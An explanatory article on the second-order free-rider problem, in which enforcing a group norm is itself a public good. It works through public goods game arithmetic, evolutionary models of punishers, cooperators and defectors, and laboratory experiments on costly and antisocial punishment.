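# The second-order free-rider problem in decentralized punishment

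## Why punishing rule-breakers is itself a public good

The second-order free-rider problem, from the theory of collective action, arises in groups that have a rule but no authority to enforce it. Members have to punish rule-breakers themselves, which takes time or money and sometimes leads to a fight. Everyone benefits when people keep the rule, including those who never punish, so each member does best when somebody else does the punishing. If they all wait for someone else, nobody punishes and the rule lapses.

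Strikers face the problem when a few colleagues keep working, and so do villagers who share a pasture. It may also matter for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by taking actions such as using software or spending money. If an agent is dangerous, companies and governments might each have to act against it, and no world authority can compel them to.

Confronting someone who jumps a petrol queue is a small-scale example of punishment as a public good. During the fuel shortage of 1979, American drivers got into fistfights with people who cut into the line, and someone shot one queue-jumper dead. Fehr and Gächter (1999) point out in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* that an orderly queue benefits everybody in it. The driver who confronts a queue-jumper takes all the risk, but also protects the places of the drivers who stay in their cars.

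The ordinary free-rider problem underlies this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, it tends to appear when each person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, when a person probably loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and when one person's choice has little effect on what the others do. David Hume described it in 1739–40 using the example of neighbours draining a shared meadow. Two neighbours can agree to do it because each sees that the project fails if he drops out, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

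### The public goods game

Economists study the problem with the public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment y and decides how much of it, g, to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Fehr and Gächter write the payoff of player i as

π_i = y − g_i + a(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n), where 0 < a < 1 < na.

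The number a is the marginal per-capita return, or what each player gets back from one unit in the pot. It equals the multiplier divided by the number of players, n. Because a is below one, a player loses 1 − a on each unit they contribute, whatever the others do. The group as a whole still gains from that unit, since na is above one.

Fehr and Gächter used groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, a multiplier of 1.6. If all four players contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the 60 tokens become 96 and each player receives 24. The fourth player also keeps the original 20 and ends with 44. That player is a first-order free rider, someone who enjoys the public good without contributing to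 it.

The three contributors have no good way to respond to the free rider in the basic game. If one of them stops contributing in protest, this lowers the free rider's earnings by 8 tokens, but it also lowers those of the two other contributors by 8 each. Fehr and Gächter therefore added a second stage to each round for peer punishment, in which players see what everyone contributed and can each pay to reduce any other player's earnings. In their version, each punishment point removes a tenth of what the target earned in the round. One point costs the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

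If the players are selfish, adding the punishment stage changes nothing. Suppose that everyone cares only about money, that everyone knows this about everyone else, and that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working towards the first. At the end of round ten, the contributions are already in the pot and no further round will follow, so punishing costs money and brings no benefit, and nobody does it. Players foresee this when they decide what to contribute in round ten, so they keep everything. Punishing in round nine can't change what happens in round ten, so nobody punishes or contributes in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so selfish players never punish or contribute.

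The conclusion depends on punishment being against the punisher's interest when it is carried out. Fehr and Gächter contrast their game with a 1989 model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, in which it is in players' interest to ostracise a defector. Selfish players in that model can sustain cooperation in every round but the last.

The selfish prediction is also a poor forecast of what people do. Students in Fehr and Gächter's laboratory punished free riders heavily, and contributions rose. The prediction matters because it isolates what needs explaining. The puzzle concerns the second-order free rider, who contributes but leaves the cost of punishing to others. This player puts in the full 20 tokens every round, so their contributions look faultless. But after any round in which someone punished, the second-order free rider is richer than the punisher by exactly the amount the punisher spent on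 punishing.

### One fine in a group of four and a group of forty

Backward induction works only when everyone knows in advance which round will be the last. Neighbours and trading partners seldom know this, and someone who has just been fined may start contributing for fear of another fine. Punishing can therefore benefit the punisher in later rounds, though the benefit may not exceed what the punisher gave up to punish.

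The endowment is still 20 and the multiplier 1.6, and every token the punisher spends takes three from the target, a fine-to-fee ratio that experimenters often use. One player holds back and the rest contribute everything.

With four players, a player who contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens but loses 8 from the pot, for a net gain of 12. A fine just above 12 makes this unprofitable, and if each token spent on punishment removes three, the fine costs the punisher about 4. Fehr and Gächter's price list gives almost the same result, since three punishment points cost 4 tokens and take 13.2 from a free rider who holds 44. Once the free rider contributes again, each player gets 8 more tokens per round, so after one round the punisher has recovered the cost and gained another 4 tokens.

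With forty players, each contribution is split among ten times as many people, so the marginal per-capita return falls to 0.04. A player who keeps 20 tokens instead of contributing them gives up only 0.8 tokens from the pot, for a net gain of 19.2.

| | Four players | Forty players |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal per-capita return | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Fine needed to deter one free rider | just above 12 | just above 19.2 |
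| Cost to the punisher | about 4 | about 6.4 |
| Return to each player per restored round | 8 | 0.8 |
| Lone punisher's balance after one such round | about +4 | about −5.6 |
| Return per restored round to everyone but the target | 24 | 31.2 |

The larger group would gain more from the fine than the smaller group, 31.2 tokens against 24, but none of its members has a reason to impose it alone. A lone punisher would break even only if one fine kept the free rider contributing for eight rounds. If nine players split the cost, each would pay about 0.71 tokens and get 0.8 back in the first round, but someone would have to organise them.

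The figure of 31.2 leaves out the target, who loses 19.2 tokens per round by contributing. Counting everyone, a restored contribution adds 12 tokens per round to a group of either size. The fine destroys about 16 tokens in the small group and 25.6 in the large one, including the punisher's cost. The small group therefore has a net gain by the second round of restored contributions, and the large group by the third. Punishment still benefits the group of forty, provided someone is willing to carry it out.

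In general, the fine has to exceed y(1 − a), and the punisher pays a third of the fine. One round of restored contribution returns ay to the punisher, so a lone punisher profits within one round when a is greater than one quarter. With a multiplier of 1.6, this condition holds in groups of up to six.

The example does not show that large groups cannot police themselves, because group size matters less here than it seems. The example holds the multiplier fixed, so each new player reduces everyone's share. The sociologist Pamela Oliver (1993) warns in *Formal Models of Collective Action* that any model that divides the payoff by group size will produce a harmful effect of group size, because the modeller has built one in. Some goods are not divided in this way. A flood wall, for example, protects the fortieth house on the street as well as the fourth. If the return stayed at 0.4 in a group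 of forty, the fine would again be about 12, the cost about 4 and the return 8, and a lone punisher would gain just as in the small group.

### The volunteer's dilemma and the missing hero

In the four-player case, the player who imposes the fine ends one restored round about 4 tokens ahead, while the two contributors who don't punish end it 8 ahead. One fine is enough, so a second would be wasted. Each of the three would therefore punish if sure that nobody else would, but would prefer that somebody else did it.

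This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one person's sacrifice is enough for everyone and each player hopes someone else will make it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed it as a social trap that, unlike others, has no dominant strategy, meaning no choice that is best whatever the others do. A selfish player in the public goods game always does best by holding back, but the best choice in a volunteer's dilemma depends on what the others do, and everyone may end up waiting for someone else to act.

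The forty-player case is harder. In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) distinguish the two situations by comparing the punisher's cost, K, with the punisher's benefit, U. If U exceeds K, the group faces a volunteer's dilemma. If K exceeds U, it faces what they call a missing hero dilemma, in which a selfish player never punishes, even when certain that no one else will.

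They tested both with 216 students in Zurich. In each group of four, one member could steal 50 units from each of the other three. Any victim could pay to have everyone's money restored, and one payment was enough. When all three victims faced a price of 25 units, at least one of them paid in 73 per cent of the thefts. At a price of 55 units, more than a victim stood to recover, the figure was 44 per cent. If all the players had been selfish, it would have been zero. So the gap between cost and return influences whether victims pay but does not fully determine it. However, a victim who paid 55 units to recover 50 lost only 5. The lone punisher among forty pays eight times what one restored round returns, and the experiment is little guide to how many people would do that.

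### From Olson to Heckathorn

Social scientists came to the second-order problem through an objection to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), in which the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act on their common interests merely because they have them. A union, for example, wins higher wages for members and non-members alike, so workers can get the raise without paying dues. Olson's answer was the selective incentive, which is either a private reward for those who take part, such as cheap insurance for union members, or a private penalty for those who do not, such as a beating for strikebreakers.

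But someone has to provide the incentive. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer pointed out in 1970 that if collective action is never rational, providing rewards and penalties to encourage it cannot be rational either, since everyone who wants the common good benefits from them. They therefore dismissed selective incentives. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, agreed that using a selective incentive provides a public good and invites free riding, but disagreed that this was a reason to dismiss such incentives. The costs and returns of using one differ from those of contributing, so a person may have good reason to do one and no reason to do the other.

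Oliver gives one inequality for contributing and another for using an incentive. A person contributes when the reward or penalty at stake is larger than the cost of contributing minus the gain from it. In the four-player game that difference is 20 − 8 = 12 tokens, so a player does not contribute when nobody expects a fine. A person uses an incentive when the change it makes in other people's behaviour is worth more to the user than the incentive costs. Here the change is worth 8 tokens and the incentive costs 4, so a player gains 4 tokens by punishing but loses 12 by contributing. Olson called a group "privileged" if a member gains by supplying the good alone, and Heckathorn later used the term for one of the games in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (1996). In that sense the group of four is privileged for punishing but not for contributing.

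Oliver also noticed that enforcement takes more resources when more people break the rule. Rewards go to everyone who cooperates, but penalties go only to those who don't, so a penalty takes fewer resources the better it works. If everyone complies, the group only has to maintain the threat. In the forty-player game, deterring one free rider costs 6.4 tokens and deterring twenty costs 128. Penalties therefore suit strikes and vaccination campaigns, where nearly everyone has to take part, but they are a heavy burden for a group in which most people already ignore the rule. When compliance is high, an enforcer may see little reason to spend resources catching the last few violators. Enforcement then slackens, violations spread, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Oliver thought this cycle was common in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren. People who are punished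 may also resent it, and some retaliate, which increases the burden on whoever punishes next.

People in real groups may fail to act for reasons other than free riding. Oliver's 1993 review cites a study of residents who had an opinion about restarting the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor but had not joined any group contesting it. Few were knowingly leaving the work to others. Most criticised the organisations, said nobody had asked them, or had no time. Some failures to punish probably have equally ordinary causes.

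In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that a system for punishing rule-breakers is itself a public good, and tested the argument on groups that could pay into a common fund for punishing low contributors. The problem's current name appears in the title of the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's 1989 article, *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*. Heckathorn found that people's willingness to enforce a rule can be surprisingly robust compared with their willingness to follow it.

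A player can profit from enforcing a rule while breaking it. In the four-player game, suppose everyone starts by contributing nothing, so each player keeps 20 tokens a round. One player then fines the other three, at a cost of about 12 tokens, but still contributes nothing. If the fines work and the other three contribute 20 tokens each, the enforcer receives 24 tokens from the pot and keeps the original 20. After one round, the enforcer is about 12 tokens ahead.

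Heckathorn concluded that this kind of hypocrisy, despite its bad reputation, may help collective action start and survive hard times. The hypocrisy in the example need not last, because any of the three new contributors can now spend 4 tokens to fine the hypocrite and get 8 back in the next round, when all four contribute. Oliver describes the same sequence in Heckathorn's models, where members press others to comply while defecting themselves, until the pressure is enough to make everyone comply. Many of the simulated groups instead settle into a division of labour in which some members cooperate and others impose the sanctions that make them do so.

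These results come from models in which an outside authority penalises the whole group whenever any member defects, as a guard might punish a whole cell block. The members then have a strong reason to watch one another. They can also punish anyone who obeys the authority, and some of Heckathorn's groups do. Without an outside authority, a hypocrite in a large group has much less reason to punish others. In the forty-player game, a player who fines one free rider is still 5.6 tokens down after the free rider contributes for one round. Contributing leaves a player 19.2 tokens down. Enforcement is therefore still much the smaller sacrifice, and a moderately angry player might fine someone else while continuing to hold back, though a selfish player would neither fine nor contribute.

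## How cooperators who never punish displace those who do

A group could keep its rule if enough members were angry enough to punish at a loss, but only while it still had such members. Researchers use evolutionary game theory to work out whether it would keep them. Players in these models each follow a fixed strategy rather than calculating which action would benefit them most. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, because their users have more offspring or because other people copy them.

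The standard model has three strategies. Defectors contribute nothing, so they are first-order free riders. Cooperators contribute but never punish, so they are second-order free riders. Punishers contribute and fine every defector in their group. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) model groups of n players drawn at random from a very large population. Contributing costs c, contributions are multiplied by r, and each punisher pays γ to take β from each defector.

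### The gap between cooperators and punishers

Cooperators and punishers pay the same contribution and get the same share of the pot, so they differ only in what punishing costs. Let y be the share of defectors in the population. A punisher has n − 1 fellow members, of whom (n − 1)y are defectors on average, and pays γ for each. The gap is therefore

cooperator's payoff − punisher's payoff = γ(n − 1)y.

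If punishing a defector costs 1 and groups have ten members, cooperators earn 4.5 more than punishers when half the population defects and 0.18 more when 2 per cent does. The two earn the same only when there are no defectors. The fine, β, does not appear in the formula for this gap because, although a heavier fine deters more defectors, cooperators benefit from that as much as punishers do.

In the usual equations for imitation, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If x is the share of cooperators and z the share of punishers, it follows that

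d/dt ln(z/x) = −γ(n − 1)y.

In the model, the ratio of punishers to cooperators can fall or stay constant but never rise. It falls 25 times more slowly with 2 per cent defectors than with 50 per cent.

Punishers can still keep defectors out if there are enough of them. Suppose groups of ten play the earlier game, with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If everyone else contributes, a defector keeps 20 tokens and loses 3.2 from the pot, for a net gain of 16.8. If each punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from the defector, nine punishers take 27. Defecting therefore leaves a player worse off on average when punishers make up more than about 62 per cent of the population. In general, the minimum share is (n − r)c / (βn(n − 1)), where n is the group size, r the multiplier, c the contribution and β the number of tokens each punisher takes from a defector.

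### Drift

Above that minimum, the defectors die out and leave a mixture of cooperators and punishers. Everyone now earns the same, so who copies whom is a matter of luck and the share of punishers changes at random, which biologists call neutral drift. Occasionally someone defects, and punishing them lowers the punishers' earnings, so their share tends to fall slightly. Eventually it drops below the minimum, and the next defector gains by defecting. As defectors multiply, punishers have more punishing to do and earn even less than the cooperators who never punish, so they disappear fastest when defection is spreading.

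Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, calculated the outcome for a population of 100 that plays in groups of five. Contributing costs 1, contributions are multiplied by 3, and a punisher pays 0.3 to impose a fine of 1. A lone cooperator among punishers has a 1 per cent chance of eventually taking over the population, the same as any one player in 100 would have by luck alone. A lone defector among cooperators has an 8 per cent chance of taking over. If new strategies appear only rarely, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone defecting, even if it started with only punishers.

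The population stays at universal defection because a lone punisher does worse than the defectors. A punisher in a group with four defectors receives 0.6 from the pot, loses 1 by contributing and 1.2 by punishing, and ends at −1.6. The four defectors each end at −0.4, and defectors in other groups end at zero. A solution to the second-order problem therefore has to explain both how punishers become common and how they survive once they are.

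### Selection between groups

Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson (2003) pointed out in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* that a contributor makes the full contribution however few defectors there are, whereas a punisher sacrifices less as defectors become rare. A force favouring helpful behaviour might therefore be too weak to sustain contributions by itself but strong enough to preserve punishers, who then sustain the contributions.

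The force they proposed was conflict between groups. They simulated 128 groups, starting with one group of punishers and 127 of defectors. After each round, players compared their earnings with another player's and tended to copy that player if he or she had earned more. 99 per cent of these comparisons were within a group, and the other 1 per cent were between groups, which allowed strategies to spread from one group to another. Groups also met in random pairs, and 1.5 per cent of these meetings led to a conflict. The group with fewer defectors was more likely to win, and copies of its members replaced the losers.

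In the simulation, contributing lowered a player's payoff by 0.2, and punishing would have lowered it by the same amount if everybody else had defected. Contributors failed to contribute by mistake 2 per cent of the time, so punishers always had mistakes to punish. In a group without deliberate defectors, punishing these mistakes lowered a punisher's payoff by about 0.004 per round, a fiftieth of the loss from contributing. Occasional conflict between groups can make up for a loss that small. A group of cooperators with no defectors is just as strong as a group of punishers, but it doesn't stay free of defectors for long, so the groups that keep winning are mostly those with punishers.

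Without punishers, cooperation survived only in quite small groups. Punishment sustained it in much larger groups, but only when migration was low. Cooperation fell steeply as migration rose, because migration makes groups more alike and conflict between groups favors cooperation less when they differ little.

The result for large groups also depends on how the model divides the work of punishing. Boyd and colleagues divided each fine, and the cost of imposing it, by the size of the group. For the same share of defectors, a punisher in a group of a hundred therefore bears no more total cost than one in a group of ten. This is reasonable if punishers can share the work. If each has to confront every defector separately, the earlier formula applies, and with 2 per cent defectors and a cost of 1, the gap rises from 0.18 in groups of ten to 1.98 in groups of a hundred.

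Some researchers doubt that conflict between groups is necessary. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* distinguishes punishment that only makes free riders worse off from punishment that turns them into contributors. Their contributions also benefit the punisher, who may therefore gain at least as much as they lose by punishing, as happened in the group of four.

### The option to stay out

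Boyd and colleagues started with a whole group of punishers, which leaves open where the first ones came from. Hauert and colleagues found a possible answer by giving players the option not to take part. In a commentary, Boyd and Mathew (2007) called this the first cogent answer to how punishment gets established.

Non-participants live on a small fixed income of 1, like someone who gathers mushrooms instead of joining the hunt. That is less than the 2 that each player earns when everyone contributes, but more than the zero that each earns when everyone defects. Hauert and colleagues assumed that new strategies appear so rarely that one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. The population then moves between four uniform states, with these chances that a lone newcomer takes over:

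| Current population | Newcomer | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 8% |
| Defectors | Non-participant | 25% |
| Non-participants | Cooperator | 7% |
| Non-participants | Punisher | 7% |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 1% |

Non-participants displace defectors because a small safe income is better than nothing. Once most people stay out, the few who take part play in small groups, and the dilemma disappears. With a multiplier of 3 and only two participants, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to the person who contributed it. Because contributing is now profitable, either cooperators or punishers take over from the non-participants. If cooperators take over, defectors soon follow and the cycle starts again. Punishers, however, remain dominant until cooperators drift in.

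Punishers are no better than cooperators at taking over the population, but they last much longer once they do. The population spends 72 per cent of its time with punishers, 14 per cent with cooperators, 9 per cent with non-participants and 5 per cent with defectors. Cooperators still displace punishers in this model, but the option not to participate allows punishers to return.

When punishers also fined people for not taking part, their share fell from 72 to 40 per cent, because it became harder for them to take over from non-participants. Hauert and colleagues point out that nobody can opt out of some projects, such as preserving the climate. Their model predicts widespread defection in those cases.

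The mechanism can also fail when people who stay out of the project help or harm it. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) models both effects. Someone who leaves public healthcare for a private clinic, for example, helps by making the public waiting room less crowded. When non-participants received a payoff of 0.5 and had no effect on the others, punishers made up 86 per cent of the long-run population. When each non-participant also added 1 to the public good, defectors took over completely, because they benefited from that help and no longer did worse than non-participants. When each non-participant instead took 1 away, punishers still prevailed if the payoff for staying out was 0.5, but if it was 1, their share dropped to 13 per cent and most of the population stayed out.

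### When defectors and outsiders punish too

So far only contributors have punished, and they have punished only people who broke the rule. Laboratory subjects also punish people who cooperated, which is called antisocial punishment. *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) allows for this by letting everyone punish anyone. Each player contributes, defects or stays out as a "loner", and may punish any combination of contributors, defectors and loners, which gives 24 strategies.

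Averaged over 100,000 random sets of parameters, cooperation was 34 per cent without punishment and 87 per cent when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished. With all 24 strategies, it was 34 per cent again. Punishment still protects cooperators from defectors, but it protects loners from cooperators and defectors from loners just as well. The cycle can therefore stop at any stage, and the stage at which everyone contributes no longer has an advantage over the others.

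The second-order problem is reversed in this setting. Everyone would gain if they all stopped punishing, but anyone who stopped alone would lose their protection against newcomers. Rand and Nowak therefore describe refraining from punishment as the cooperative act and punishing as second-order defection. High cooperation appeared mainly where the public good was very productive and punishment was almost harmless. Where cooperation exceeded 65 per cent, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all parameter sets.

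This depends heavily on the loners. Julián García and Arne Traulsen found in 2012 that selection favours cooperation again if defectors can punish contributors but loners can't. It may seem odd that people who want no part in a project would give up some of their own payoff to punish those who work on it, but Rand and Nowak found some support for their version in online experiments. People who chose to stay out when they could were more likely to punish high contributors in a later game they had to play. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) offers a political parallel in which the public does not defend its institutions and penalises those who do.

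Punishment that supports cooperation can emerge even when every strategy is allowed. In García and Traulsen (2019), *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, players who coordinate their punishment can establish it from scratch, though antisocial and opportunistic players limit how long it lasts.

Antisocial punishers have a free-rider problem of their own. Defectors who fine contributors have to pay to do so, while defectors who fine nobody still benefit from any protection the fines provide. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, showed that this free-riding can save cooperation. They placed players on a square grid where each one interacts with and copies only its neighbours. The starting strategies were cooperators and defectors who don't punish,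 cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators.

With groups of five and a multiplier of 3, cooperators who don't punish soon die out. Punishing cooperators shrink to a few small clusters and lose ground wherever they directly border antisocial punishers, but a cluster can survive if it lies among plain defectors. Away from contributors, the two kinds of defector earn the same because antisocial punishers have nobody to fine. Near the cluster, antisocial punishers earn less than plain defectors because fining contributors reduces their own payoff, so plain defectors spread into their territory. The punishing cooperators advance behind them, since plain defectors don't fine anyone. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the punishing cooperators replace the remaining plain defectors too. In one test, a small cluster surrounded by a thin ring of plain defectors grew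 until it filled the grid, while a large cluster without a ring shrank.

This works only if punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff by a fairly large amount. When the loss is small, antisocial punishers do almost as well as the plain defectors beside them, and either they take over or the three strategies keep replacing one another in a cycle. When the loss is too large relative to the fine imposed, defectors win. Even on a grid of 640,000 players, the punishing cooperators nearly went extinct before they recovered. The effect disappears if players meet at random instead of keeping the same neighbours, so it is unlikely to help a large population of strangers.

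### When the return depends on the group

Most of these models fix the multiplier, but many joint projects become more productive as more people join. Wang and colleagues let the multiplier rise with the share of contributors, either in the whole population or in the player's own group. With groups of five, a contribution of 1, a fine of 0.1 and a fixed multiplier of 4.3, punishers have to make up at least 35 per cent of a population of contributors to keep defectors out. If universal contribution adds 0.5 to the multiplier, that minimum falls to 10 per cent when the bonus depends on the whole population, and to zero when it depends on each player's own group.

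The last case works because contributing has become profitable when everyone else does it. A member of a group of five contributors earns 3.8, while a defector who took that member's place would lower the multiplier for everyone and earn 3.76. Punishment is no longer needed to deter defection in such a group, so it doesn't matter if cooperators displace punishers. Universal defection remains stable, however, since a lone contributor among four defectors gets back only 0.88 of the 1 contributed. The gap between cooperators and punishers is also unchanged, because both receive the extra return. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the higher returns partially mitigate the second-order problem.

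Punishers can also reduce their costs by choosing where to punish more heavily. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) put ordinary punishers on a grid with a second kind who doubled both the fine and its cost in groups where at least half the members contributed. Defectors stopped dominating at a basic fine of about 0.46. When the second kind instead doubled the fine in groups where fewer than half contributed, the basic fine had to reach 0.54, because much of the punishment fell on defectors who had no contributors nearby to copy. At a fine of 0.5, the first rule eliminated defectors in one run, leaving 7.5 per cent cooperators and the rest punishers, while the second rule ended in universal defection.

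In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, punishers even end up more common than cooperators. This happens at any rate of return, provided that the fine exceeds the cost of imposing it and a group of punishers gets the same return as a group of cooperators. The gap is small, however. For a population of 100 in groups of five, with a fine of 0.1 and a cost of 0.01, it is two percentage points by their formula when payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy. A higher return for all-punisher groups would widen the gap, but punishers' contributions would need some reason to be worth more than other people's.

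Like Hauert and colleagues, they assume that new strategies are so rare that the population never contains more than two at a time. Cooperators and punishers therefore meet only when there are no defectors to punish, and then they earn the same. Punishers lead because they do better than cooperators against defectors. A cooperator can gain by leaving the punishing to a punisher only when a defector is also present, and this model excludes that situation.

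## Who pays to punish in public-goods experiments

The modeller chooses how many punishers an evolutionary model starts with. Experimenters test whether real people will pay to punish by having them play the public goods game for money.

Fehr and Gächter did this with 112 students in groups of four. Each student played ten rounds with the option to punish and ten without it, some in one order and some in the other. In some sessions the same four people stayed together. In the others, a computer drew new groups every round from the 24 people present. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

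| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over time among both strangers and people in fixed groups. In the last round, 75 per cent of the strangers and 53 per cent of the people in fixed groups contributed nothing. With punishment, 82.5 per cent of the people in fixed groups contributed everything in the last round. The strangers also contributed far more than they did without punishment, but they never settled on a common amount, perhaps because they had no shared history to base one on.

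Much of the effect came from the threat of punishment alone. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced the option to punish after ten rounds without it, and fell just as quickly when they removed it.

### Punishing people one will never meet again

Players in a fixed group may punish for their own gain, since they share in the return on whatever the target contributes later. When players in these groups fined someone who had held tokens back, the target contributed more in the next round 89 per cent of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every member, so an increase of that size gives each of them, including the punisher, about 1.8 tokens.

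Among strangers, punishment mostly benefits people other than the punisher. Punished players raised their contributions 78 per cent of the time, by 3.8 tokens, but they did so in their next group. The punisher had only about a 13 per cent chance of being in that group, and would not have known. To remove even that chance, Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions of six rounds in which no player met another twice, and told the players so. Contributions were not significantly different from those in the other stranger sessions. Players still fined low contributors about as heavily, even in the final round, when a fine could not improve anyone's behaviour.

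*Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* tested whether players punish for strategic reasons by keeping fines secret until play was over. When fines are visible, a player might punish in the earlier rounds in the hope that the fined free rider contributes more, that the free rider's next group responds in kind, and that the improvement eventually spreads back to the punisher. Secret fines could not start this chain, yet players punished slightly more than when they could see the fines, and also earned slightly more. The simplest remaining explanation is that players have a taste for punishing.

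Anger probably motivates people to pay to punish free riders. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 students who had not taken part in their experiment to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens while the rest of the group contributed 14 to 18. The students rated their annoyance at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 when the rest had contributed only 3 to 7. Students who imagined being the free rider expected even more anger, 6.3, which may explain why the threat of punishment raised contributions before anyone had been punished.

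### How evenly people share the punishing

The willingness to fine strangers contradicts the prediction that nobody will punish, but it doesn't mean that everyone punishes equally. The clearest count comes from a follow-up that the same two economists published in 2002. In it, 240 students played six rounds with punishment in groups of four, again without meeting anyone twice, and the fine was always three times the fee for imposing it.

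The students punished one another 1,270 times, an average of about five times each out of a possible 18. Of the students, 84 per cent punished at least once, 34 per cent more than five times, and 9 per cent more than ten times. The half who punished between one and five times could have done so at most 600 times in total, so the most active third accounted for at least 53 per cent of all punishments.

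Punishment was unevenly spread among these students, but much less so than in the models, where a player either punishes every defector or never punishes. Most of these students punished sometimes. The 16 per cent who never punished were not necessarily all second-order free riders, since some may have been holding back their own contributions and others may have met few people worth fining.

High contributors paid for most of the punishment. They punished low contributors roughly in proportion to the shortfall. In the fixed groups of the first experiment, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove two thirds of that round's earnings.

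Sharing the punishment was also cheaper in that experiment. Each further point against the same target cost at least as much as the one before, so a lone punisher paid 25 tokens to assign nine points, whereas three players who assigned three points each paid 12 in total. But players could not arrange this. They chose their fines at the same time, without talking, and afterwards learned only what they had spent and how much others had taken from them.

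### Higher contributions and lower earnings

A fine costs both the punisher and the person punished money, so a group can contribute more and still end up poorer. In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, but strangers only by the ninth. By the tenth, the gain was roughly 20 per cent in fixed groups and 10 per cent among strangers. Ten rounds were barely enough for punishment to raise strangers' earnings, so experimenters who stop there may see mainly the costs.

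Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested whether a longer game would change the balance. As Yong reported in *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (2008), they had 207 people play either ten or fifty rounds in fixed groups of three, with a fine-to-fee ratio of three to one. Every token in the pot returned half a token to each of the three, so the group gained half a token on each one contributed. From this it is possible to work out how much the fines must have cost:

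| Per player and round, compared with no punishment | Ten rounds | Fifty rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Extra contribution | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Gain from the extra contribution | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Actual change in earnings | −4.7 | about +3 |
| Implied cost of fines to both sides | 6.5 | about 1.8 |

Players in the fifty-round game contributed more than players in the ten-round game and wasted far less on fines. The difference appeared within the first ten rounds, when players who knew they had forty more to go already gave more and punished more lightly. Their earnings dropped sharply in the fiftieth round, when some players withheld contributions in the hope of escaping a fine and others fined without fear of the consequences.

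Whether punishment benefits players depends on their knowing who held back. In some fifty-round games, the screen occasionally showed a contributor as having put in nothing. With fines of ordinary strength, players earned less than those who could not punish, even in the long run. Much heavier fines only raised their earnings to about the level of players who could not punish. Players spent some of their money punishing people who had done nothing wrong, and a contributor who gets fined anyway has less reason to keep contributing.

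### Cities where contributors get fined

Some players fine contributors without any mistake about who they are. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. Groups were fixed, each token spent on a fine removed three, and nobody learned who had fined them. These are the average contributions in half of the cities:

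| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in eleven of the sixteen cities, though only weakly in some, and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

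The cities differed little in how heavily people fined those who contributed less than the punisher, but they differed greatly in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was negligible in some cities, while in others people punished generous players as harshly as free riders. The rank correlation between a city's antisocial punishment and its average contribution was −0.90.

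A shortage of people willing to fine free riders can't explain much of the gap in contributions between Boston and Athens. Where antisocial punishment was common, low contributors also responded less to being fined, perhaps because contributing more did not protect them from fines. Across groups, an extra point of average antisocial punishment was associated with contributions 2.2 tokens lower, or 1.3 after allowing for differences between cities. An extra point of punishment against free riders was associated with contributions only half a token higher. Where antisocial punishment is common, a second-order free rider who punishes nobody may do less damage than many punishers.

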